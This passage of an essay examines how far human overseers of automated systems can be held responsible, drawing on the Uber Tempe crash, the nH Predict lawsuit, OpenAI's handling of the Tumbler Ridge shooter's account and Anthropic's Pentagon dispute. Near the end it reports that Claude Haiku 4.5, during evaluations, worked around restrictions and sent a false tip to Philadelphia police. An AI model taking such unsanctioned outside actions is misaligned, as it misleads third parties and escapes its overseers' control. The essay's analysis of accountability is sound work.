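The tool's own decisions on the same applicants would serve as the baseline without human involvement. Every recruiter would also judge a shared set of 20 applications, so researchers could measure how often two recruiters disagree. Half of each group could earn a bonus for speed and the other half for finding qualified people, to test whether incentives matter as much as the Kentucky evidence suggests.

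The experiment would need to be fairly large. In the hiring example, the tool misses 70 qualified people and shortlists 50 unqualified ones, an error rate of 12%. Each group would need to make about 3,800 decisions for the experiment to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 10%. Four groups would make about 15,300 decisions in total. At five minutes each, that is roughly 1,280 hours of reading, or eight and a half hours for each of 150 recruiters. The number of decisions needed would be higher in practice, because decisions by the same recruiter tend to resemble each other.

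If recruiters who could override for any reason corrected many more errors than those limited to a list of reasons, without favouring either sex among equally qualified applicants, employers should give overseers more freedom. If the list worked just as well and recruiters using it disagreed less, supporters of clear rules would be right that a list written in advance can cover most useful exceptions. If neither kind of override helped without the full application, employers should first give recruiters the full applications and enough time to read them.

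## Can the person who reviews the output fairly be held responsible?

An employer that gives its recruiters only an AI tool's short summaries may still blame them for the capable applicants they miss. Some people would consider that fair, because the recruiters accepted pay to check the tool, and managers and applicants rely on them to do it. If overseers could excuse themselves whenever the work was dull or difficult, they would have less reason to do it well.

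Others reply that people can only take on responsibility for what they can control. This is the concern behind the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a system's failure. A recruiter with ten minutes to review 740 rejections can't control the result, whatever the job description says. Firing that recruiter wouldn't help later applicants if the replacement gets the same ten minutes.

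Hardly anyone would blame an overseer who had no power to prevent the harm, or excuse one who could easily have prevented it and didn't try. The harder cases fall in between, such as when an operator has a working brake but is doing a job that few people can do well for hours, or when a reviewer is allowed to disagree with a tool but may be disciplined for doing so.

### Feeling responsible for a crash nobody could prevent

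The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* tested how much choice people need before they feel responsible. The researchers analysed data from 274 people, who each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in flight. In each video a sound announced an emergency, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, which left different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from.

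In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. The researchers rigged the tenth so that every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

The paper reports a test statistic, H, for each measure but no effect sizes. A standard conversion, (H − 3)/270 for four groups and 274 people, estimates the share of variation in people's ranked answers explained by the number of options. Psychologists often call 6% a medium effect and 14% a large one.

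| Rating | H | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Having caused the crash, or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Having understood or foreseen the crash | 18.56 | 6% |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | 3% |

People with only one option felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less causally linked to the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The abstract reports no change in how responsible people judged the AI system to be, but the paper's results include a small difference between the groups with one and six options.

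These ratings measure how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. Because every action failed in the tenth round, people with six options had no more power to prevent that crash than people with one. They felt more responsible because they thought they'd had a real choice. People can also feel less responsible than they are. A recruiter who has stopped reading rejected applications because the tool is usually right may feel little responsibility for an error that would have taken five minutes to find.

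An employer could exploit this by offering overseers two useless options, which might make them feel responsible without giving them any control. The researchers warn against such pseudo-choices. They also acknowledge that their participants probably had little experience with drones and faced no real consequences. The experiment doesn't show whether people who feel responsible do the job better. In the first nine rounds, the group with one option made the most accurate decisions, but only because the AI system had already removed the wrong options.

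### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the car.

Uber had told its operators clearly what to do. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, they had to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control if the car did anything unsafe. Uber also banned hand-held phones. This operator had completed the test route 73 times and had signed a general agreement to follow the driving rules, although Uber had no record that she had received the phone policy.

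The NTSB's main report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), concluded that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have stopped the car. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers disputed part of this, saying she was looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

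The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just soften it.

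The company had also removed or neglected other safeguards:

- When the operator joined in June 2017, two people rode in each car. Uber moved her to working alone that October.
- Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.
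- A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.
- The test division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, so "probable cause" is a safety finding.

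Prosecutors did assign it. The county attorney's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter, Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). The case went back to Maricopa County, where the operator later faced a charge of negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses.

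The prosecutor told the judge that Uber had relied on the operator to be its "eyes and ears", 12News reported. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. Both arguments have some merit. On the NTSB's account, she had a working brake and enough time, she knew the job, and she chose to stream a show, so she deserves some blame. She would deserve much less if her mind had wandered, because research cited by the NTSB found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. The argument that she accepted responsibility when she took the job is also weaker than it seems, because Uber removed the second employee afterward.

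Uber's failures don't excuse the operator's, but they made the harm more likely, and correcting them probably did more for safety than punishing her. Uber had already fired nine operators for breaking the phone rules, which did not prevent this crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed a camera system that raised an alert if the operator looked away for several seconds. These changes protect pedestrians even when an operator is careless, and Uber made them more than four years before the court sentenced her.

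### Nursing-home stays and the nH Predict tool

In a Minnesota lawsuit, patients are suing UnitedHealth Group over the use of a tool called nH Predict. Their complaint names no individual reviewer as a defendant. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the public health insurance that covers older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages care for patients who go to a nursing facility after leaving hospital, uses the tool.

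The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

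On paper, the reviewers' job was to judge what each patient needed. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two levels of review. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who applies Medicare's criteria. One criterion is whether the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only an inpatient stay can provide. The criteria do not include whether the stay matches the tool's estimate.

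According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, which traces the story to a November 2023 investigation by the news site STAT, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

A target that tight would leave very little room for judgement. For one patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to the average of 50 such patients, a coordinator would have ten extra days to share among them. A single patient who needed two more weeks would exceed that allowance, and the coordinator could then meet the target only by shortening other patients' stays.

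No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone's care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrides most of the patients' claims, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Two claims based on the insurance contract survived. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company says its medical directors make them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that dispute for later in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the parties were still arguing about damages in August.

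The most widely quoted figure in the case is weak evidence of how often the denials are wrong. *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (Skilled Nursing News, 2025) reports the patients' allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, which many people have called a 90% error rate. But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If that means 20 appeals for every 10,000 denials, a 90% success rate amounts to 18 reversals, and we don't know how many of the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The patients also accuse UnitedHealth of approving appeals that reach the late stages so that nobody completes the process. If so, some reversals may reflect legal tactics instead of mistakes.

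The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is a good reason to investigate, but the company adopted the tool and handed the reviews to naviHealth at the same time, so the rise could have come from the tool, the new reviewers, their targets, or some combination.

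If the reported target was real, the coordinators could still approve care, but they risked discipline for doing so. How far this excuses a coordinator depends on what they and the patient each stood to lose. A smaller bonus is a poor excuse for ending the care of someone who can't walk, while the likely loss of a job is a better one. The managers who set the target would not have this excuse.

### Why automation bias is hard to prove

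In both cases, someone may argue that the overseer trusted the machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier explain why a court would struggle to establish this under the AI Act. A legal case usually concerns one decision or a few, but psychologists normally need many decisions to detect a bias. When a recruiter approves a wrongful rejection, the file looks the same whether they read the application and agreed with the tool, read it with the tool's score in mind, or never opened it.

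Courts could ask for an experiment that recreates the working conditions, but this would probably be too expensive and slow. A standard psychological test might be cheaper, but none yet exists for automation bias, and researchers still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious social bias predicts behaviour. A court also needs to know what the right decision would have been, and the parties often disagree about that.

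Even a good experiment might not settle an individual claim. Suppose recruiters assess 100 qualified women. Without the tool they reject 30, but when the tool wrongly advises rejection they reject 60. This would be strong evidence of automation bias. Suppose one of those 60 women then sues. If the recruiters would have rejected the same 30 anyway, the tool made the difference for the other 30, so the chance that it did in her case is 50%. Claimants in ordinary American civil cases have to show that their account is more likely than not, so she would fall just short.

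Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine how people worked. An expert could look at what the employer told its recruiters about automation bias, or check time stamps for signs of inattention. This works best in extreme cases. A recruiter who approved 740 rejections in ten minutes spent an average of 0.8 seconds on each and cannot have read them. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a similar allegation against another insurer, Cigna, whose doctors are said to have denied claims in batches at about one a second.

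Slower reviews are harder to interpret, because a person can spend five minutes on an application and still rely on the score. Spatola reports research in which tools that gave direct answers made people more reliant on them over time. When the tools later gave wrong answers, people missed even obvious errors. These people may have been trying hard, so the missed errors are weak evidence that they were careless.

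It is also unclear who should answer for automation bias once someone has proved it. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the employer controls workload, shifts and training. All of these can contribute to the bias, but the AI Act mentions it only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should also have to make overseers aware of the bias, as far as they control its causes. Otherwise each company could blame the other, or both could blame the recruiter because he or she had been warned.

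### When to blame, when to ask for reasons, and when to refuse

Blame is fair when an overseer had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the harm but failed to do so out of carelessness or ill will. For example, a recruiter deserves blame for watching football and signing the form when they had the full applications and 15 hours to read a sample.

If the recruiter reads the sample carefully and still misses a qualified woman, the recruiter is not to blame. On Kiener's account of strict answerability, the recruiter may still owe her an explanation of how they checked, and the people who chose the sample size may owe her an explanation too.

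Whoever gave the recruiter only ten minutes to review 740 rejections deserves most of the blame for the applicants the recruiter missed. But if the recruiter signs a statement that they reviewed every application, they are to blame for the false statement, because they could have refused to sign. The statement also does harm if it persuades a manager that no further check is necessary.

That last point suggests that overseers should refuse the role if their employer won't give them the time, information or authority they need to do the check, and other people will take greater risks because they believe someone is doing it. For example, Uber's design relied on the operator to brake in emergencies when the software would not. An operator who cannot stay alert may be more dangerous than no operator, because a company with nobody to put behind the wheel might have kept the car off public roads.

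One objection to resigning is that someone less scrupulous will take the job. Staying can be the better choice if the overseer can still prevent some harm and tells everyone who relies on their reviews what they are not checking. Many people also cannot afford to resign. Employers therefore shouldn't treat the fact that an overseer stayed as proof that the conditions were acceptable.

### What evidence would settle a disputed case

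In the Tempe case, the most useful missing evidence was how other operators behaved. Uber usually checked videos only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the 18 it caught don't show how common phone use was. Investigators could have watched videos of a random sample of the 254 operators who worked there. If most of them looked away for long periods, the job itself was probably the main problem, but if this operator was one of very few who did, her own choices would matter more.

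In the nH Predict case, the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also produce documents about the tool from its internal AI Review Board, but it may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. The personnel records could show whether the 1% target existed and whether managers enforced it, but they are less likely to show whether physicians reached their own conclusions.

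To check whether the reviewers used their own medical judgement, independent physicians could review a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed, without seeing the tool's estimate. If the physicians would have ended care at about the same time, the original reviewers may have followed the estimate because it was right. If the physicians would usually have allowed many more days, but the original reviewers ended care on the date the tool estimated, that would be strong evidence that the tool or the targets had replaced medical judgement.

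An employer with a hiring tool could collect similar evidence before anyone complains. Recruiters could record their own decisions on a random sample of applications before seeing the tool's scores, and the software could log whether they later changed them. If recruiters often abandoned a correct decision after seeing a wrong score, the employer would know their review was failing and could no longer claim that a particular recruiter's mistake was a surprise.

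## Who may act on a standard stricter than the law?

An employer that discovers its reviews are failing may have no legal duty to stop using the tool, but it could apply a stricter standard of its own. People disagree about whether companies and overseers may apply such a standard when their choice affects others, whether they ever must, and where their authority comes from.

One answer is that only elected bodies may add to what the law requires, since voters cannot remove a company's safety team or a private standards committee. Another is that anyone who can prevent serious harm must act, whether or not the law requires it. In a well-known 1972 version of this principle, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A more modest answer is that private actors may bind themselves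 but not others. An employer could then reject a lawful hiring tool but could not make its competitors do the same.

Hart and Dworkin explained how judges should handle situations the rules don't cover, but in three cases from 2025 and 2026, companies had to act before any judge was involved.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, five of them students, and finally herself. About two dozen others were injured, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

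An automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI decided that she had broken the rules but that the case did not warrant a referral.

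The messages are not public. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that she described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI said it found the account through its checks for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). One family's complaint describes the flag as "gun violence activity and planning". The wording matters because a plan is evidence of intent, whereas a violent scenario could be fiction.

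The two sides also disagree about who made the decision. The people suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Lawsuits filed in September allege that company leaders vetoed the recommendation and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

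No court or official inquiry has yet published findings on these points. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating, but OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Why OpenAI did not call the police

OpenAI's own rule was to notify police of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it found no credible or imminent planning in the account. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, the company said it also considers privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

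The law seems to have let OpenAI choose whether to share the data with the authorities. Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. OpenAI's privacy policy also allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to, as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting' school* (2026) points out.

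A threat is credible if the person may really carry it out, and imminent if they may do so soon. Requiring both makes sense when there is time for a gentler response than a police visit. But once OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's account, it had little else to offer. She opened a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. The requirement of imminence therefore ruled out a warning at the only time OpenAI's staff are known to have looked at her messages.

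OpenAI's reviewers probably didn't know that police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI would have let the police consider its information alongside their own. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented an attack eight months later.

### How many false alarms is a warning worth?

A rule for warning the police has to cover every user who writes about violence, and very few of them will attack anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers examine 5,000 of these users' accounts a year and that five of the users will carry out an attack. Suppose also that police prevent one in four of the attacks they hear about in advance.

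| Rule | Accounts reported | Future attackers reported | Needless reports | Attacks prevented on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only the most worrying | 200 | 3 | 197 | 0.75 |
| Report every violent account | 5,000 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.25 |

Compared with reporting nobody, the narrow rule produces about 263 needless reports for each attack it prevents. The broad rule adds 4,798 needless reports and prevents half an attack more, or about 9,600 needless reports for each additional attack prevented. Many people would accept 263 needless reports to prevent a school shooting, but 9,600 is much harder to justify. Armed officers may frighten or injure a harmless person, and people who fear being reported may stop telling anyone about violent thoughts.

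The example supports a threshold somewhere between reporting nobody and reporting everyone, but it cannot show whether OpenAI's threshold was too high. That depends on how many similar accounts the company reviewed and how those users later behaved.

In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) opposes compulsory reporting on privacy grounds, arguing that companies would almost inevitably have to analyse private conversations to find dangerous users. OpenAI already analyses conversations for this purpose, so the objection applies less to a warning it could have given in 2025 than to a law requiring every chatbot company to monitor its users. There is also reason to doubt that companies would handle the information well. Canadian privacy commissioners found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws when it trained its models, according to Engadget's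 *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

Human review can also weaken a company's response. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), an American legal blog, quotes a separate lawsuit in which a woman accuses OpenAI of failing to protect her from an ex-boyfriend. OpenAI had automatically deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. According to the complaint, a member of the safety team reviewed it the next day, decided the ban was a mistake and restored the account, although his chats named people he was stalking. If this is true, leaving the automatic ban in place would have been safer than relying on the reviewer's judgement.

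### What changed after the shooting

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She said only that the work with experts dated from "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect.

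In the letter, OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds for automated flags. If OpenAI adopted the looser criteria before the attack, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, including hers. Solomon later asked OpenAI to review old cases in this way. OpenAI would not comment on the request, but Solomon said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him that reassessments were under way, according to The Logic.

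In April, OpenAI still said its rule was to notify police of "an imminent and credible risk". So the main change was in how staff interpret those words, and users cannot see that interpretation. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that enforceable legal duties are needed because of the gap between what a company promises and what it does.

The Canadian government has so far chosen disclosure instead. Its Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to publish the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide when to notify police, and how often they do so. A later review would consider whether to make notification compulsory. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) describes these provisions and supports that part of the bill. A company with no criteria could comply by saying so, although the new regulator could issue guidance on when to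 contact police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. A user who only described violent scenarios might not trigger this requirement. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 1 December, when the responsible minister said he was open to amendments, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026).

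Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits, partly on the grounds that it had no legal duty to warn. These positions are consistent, because a company can believe it should have done something the law did not require.

American law generally imposes no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, but some relationships create one. In Tarasoff (1976), the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. The husband of one victim argued that a similar duty applied to OpenAI. The company replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The second point would matter even for a therapist, because California later limited therapists'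 liability to threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. The province and the school district say the full history contains more than 29,000 messages, so the two sides may be counting different things.

The judge's decision on the motion could settle whether these plaintiffs can sue over a duty to warn, but judging OpenAI's reviewers would require a separate test. Threat assessment specialists could read Van Rootselaar's June 2025 messages mixed with those of other flagged users, without knowing who later attacked anyone. If the specialists would have reported Van Rootselaar and very few others, the reviewers or their leaders decided poorly. If they would also have reported hundreds of harmless users, the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. On 17 December the judge will hear a request by the Wall Street Journal's publisher to unseal records in the case and OpenAI's request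 to move it to British Columbia.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the company's refusal to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The Pentagon began using the models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, and in September it insisted on the broader terms. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said in its court petition that it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

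The law does not ban autonomous weapons outright. The Pentagon's main rule on them, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the US government said that the right level can differ between weapons and that human judgment does not require manual control, so limits set in advance may be enough. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

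Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons was therefore stricter than the directive. A reasonable argument for such a limit is that the directive is Pentagon policy, which the department can change without a vote in Congress. A supplier that agreed to "all lawful uses" would also be agreeing to uses that its customer could later authorise by itself. Surveillance raises a similar worry, because the legislators who allowed an agency to obtain each piece of data may not have anticipated a system that can combine millions of pieces into profiles.

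The Pentagon also had a serious case. Voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for national defence, but they don't elect Anthropic. Commanders need to know that a tool will work for any use they consider lawful. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander might discover during an operation that a model refuses part of the task.

In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the military supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk in March. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and barred contractors from using them in its work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the courts reached different results:

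- In August, a federal district court in California set aside the designation under one statute. That law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court held that this did not cover a company enforcing contractual limits in good faith. It also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech.
- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

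The appeals judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but in their view the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

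Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits or decided whether they were wise. The appeals court ruled only on what the government may do to a company that keeps them. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading of the statute could reach "every government contractor". The concern is reasonable, since AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests. As a safeguard, the statute also required the Pentagon to find that the risk was significant and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the obvious alternative was to end the contract and buy from another company, without restricting what contractors could use.

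The full court could settle what the statute means if it agrees to hear the case. Congress could determine who decides on limits, either by writing limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance into law or by stating when suppliers may impose their own. The fear that Claude might refuse during an operation is easier to address. A contract could list the prohibited uses, let the Pentagon test a fixed version of the model, and forbid changes without notice. If the Pentagon still objected, its objection would be to the limits themselves.

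### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times covered the Philadelphia case. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

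Both judgements can be right. The tip apparently did little damage, but Anthropic could not have counted on that. A false tip can send detectives after an innocent person or take them away from a real lead. On Kiener's account of answerability, Anthropic owed the police an explanation. The police also needed a correction, including which tip was false, when it had arrived, and whether the same system had sent others.

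A correction is most useful before anyone acts on the tip, so Anthropic should have told the police on the day it understood what had happened. A full investigation could come later.

Probably no reporting rule set a deadline. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines those incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The EU's definition of a serious incident also seems too narrow to cover a tip that nobody followed up. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give police false information, but the delay in detecting the tip suggests that nobody at Anthropic knew about it when Claude sent it.

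Data protection law offers a model for a better rule. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it. The same deadline would have helped the Philadelphia police only if Anthropic had noticed the tip sooner, so a rule for AI agents would also need to require regular checks of their activity. If a company had to review outgoing messages every week and report errors within three days, the police would normally hear about a false tip within ten days.

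The most important missing fact is when in those two months Anthropic discovered the tip. If Anthropic discovered it in September and called the police the same day, its monitoring was at fault. If it knew in July and waited, the failure is more serious, because the company chose to leave false information in a police system.

### Testing the three answers

The view that only elected bodies may add duties is strongest for duties imposed on everyone. A law requiring every chatbot company to report users would affect millions of people who never agreed to it, so Parliament should decide whether to impose it. But the view gives little guidance to a company that the law allows, but does not require, to give a warning. It also supports the Pentagon less than it first appears to, because the demand for "all lawful uses" came from a government department, not a legislature, and an engineer does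 not normally need a legislature's permission to turn down weapons work.

The view that anyone who can prevent serious harm must act explains why so many people, including Altman, think OpenAI should have called the police. It doesn't settle the Pentagon dispute, since each side could claim to be preventing serious harm. It also needs a condition about how much someone must know before they have to act, because people who reported every suspicion about a murder would overwhelm detectives with tips like the one from Philadelphia.

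The most defensible starting point is to let private actors bind themselves but not others. Under this principle, Anthropic may refuse certain work, provided it tells the customer beforehand which tasks its model won't do. The company should not, however, secretly change a model after the military has come to rely on it.

This answer fails when the choice is whether to warn. If OpenAI reports a user, police may arrive at that person's door, and if it stays silent, possible victims don't know they are in danger. Because either choice affects outsiders, a company needs some authority beyond its own conscience to disclose private messages. The law can supply that authority by permitting disclosure in an emergency, and published criteria let users and legislators challenge how the company uses the permission. Where the evidence is strong and the possible harm is grave, the company ought to disclose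 the messages even though no law requires it to. The Philadelphia tip is a simpler case. Anthropic needed no special authority to correct it, because its own system had sent the tip and the correction imposed nothing on anyone else.

An individual overseer has less authority than a company. Suppose one of OpenAI's reviewers had recommended a referral and lost the argument. The reviewer could have objected in writing and asked for an outside expert. Calling the police on their own would have been harder to justify, because it would have exposed a user's private messages on one person's judgement when about a dozen colleagues with access to the case reportedly could not agree. The professional duty to blow the whistle when leaders fail to act would have been much stronger if the messages had named a victim and a date.
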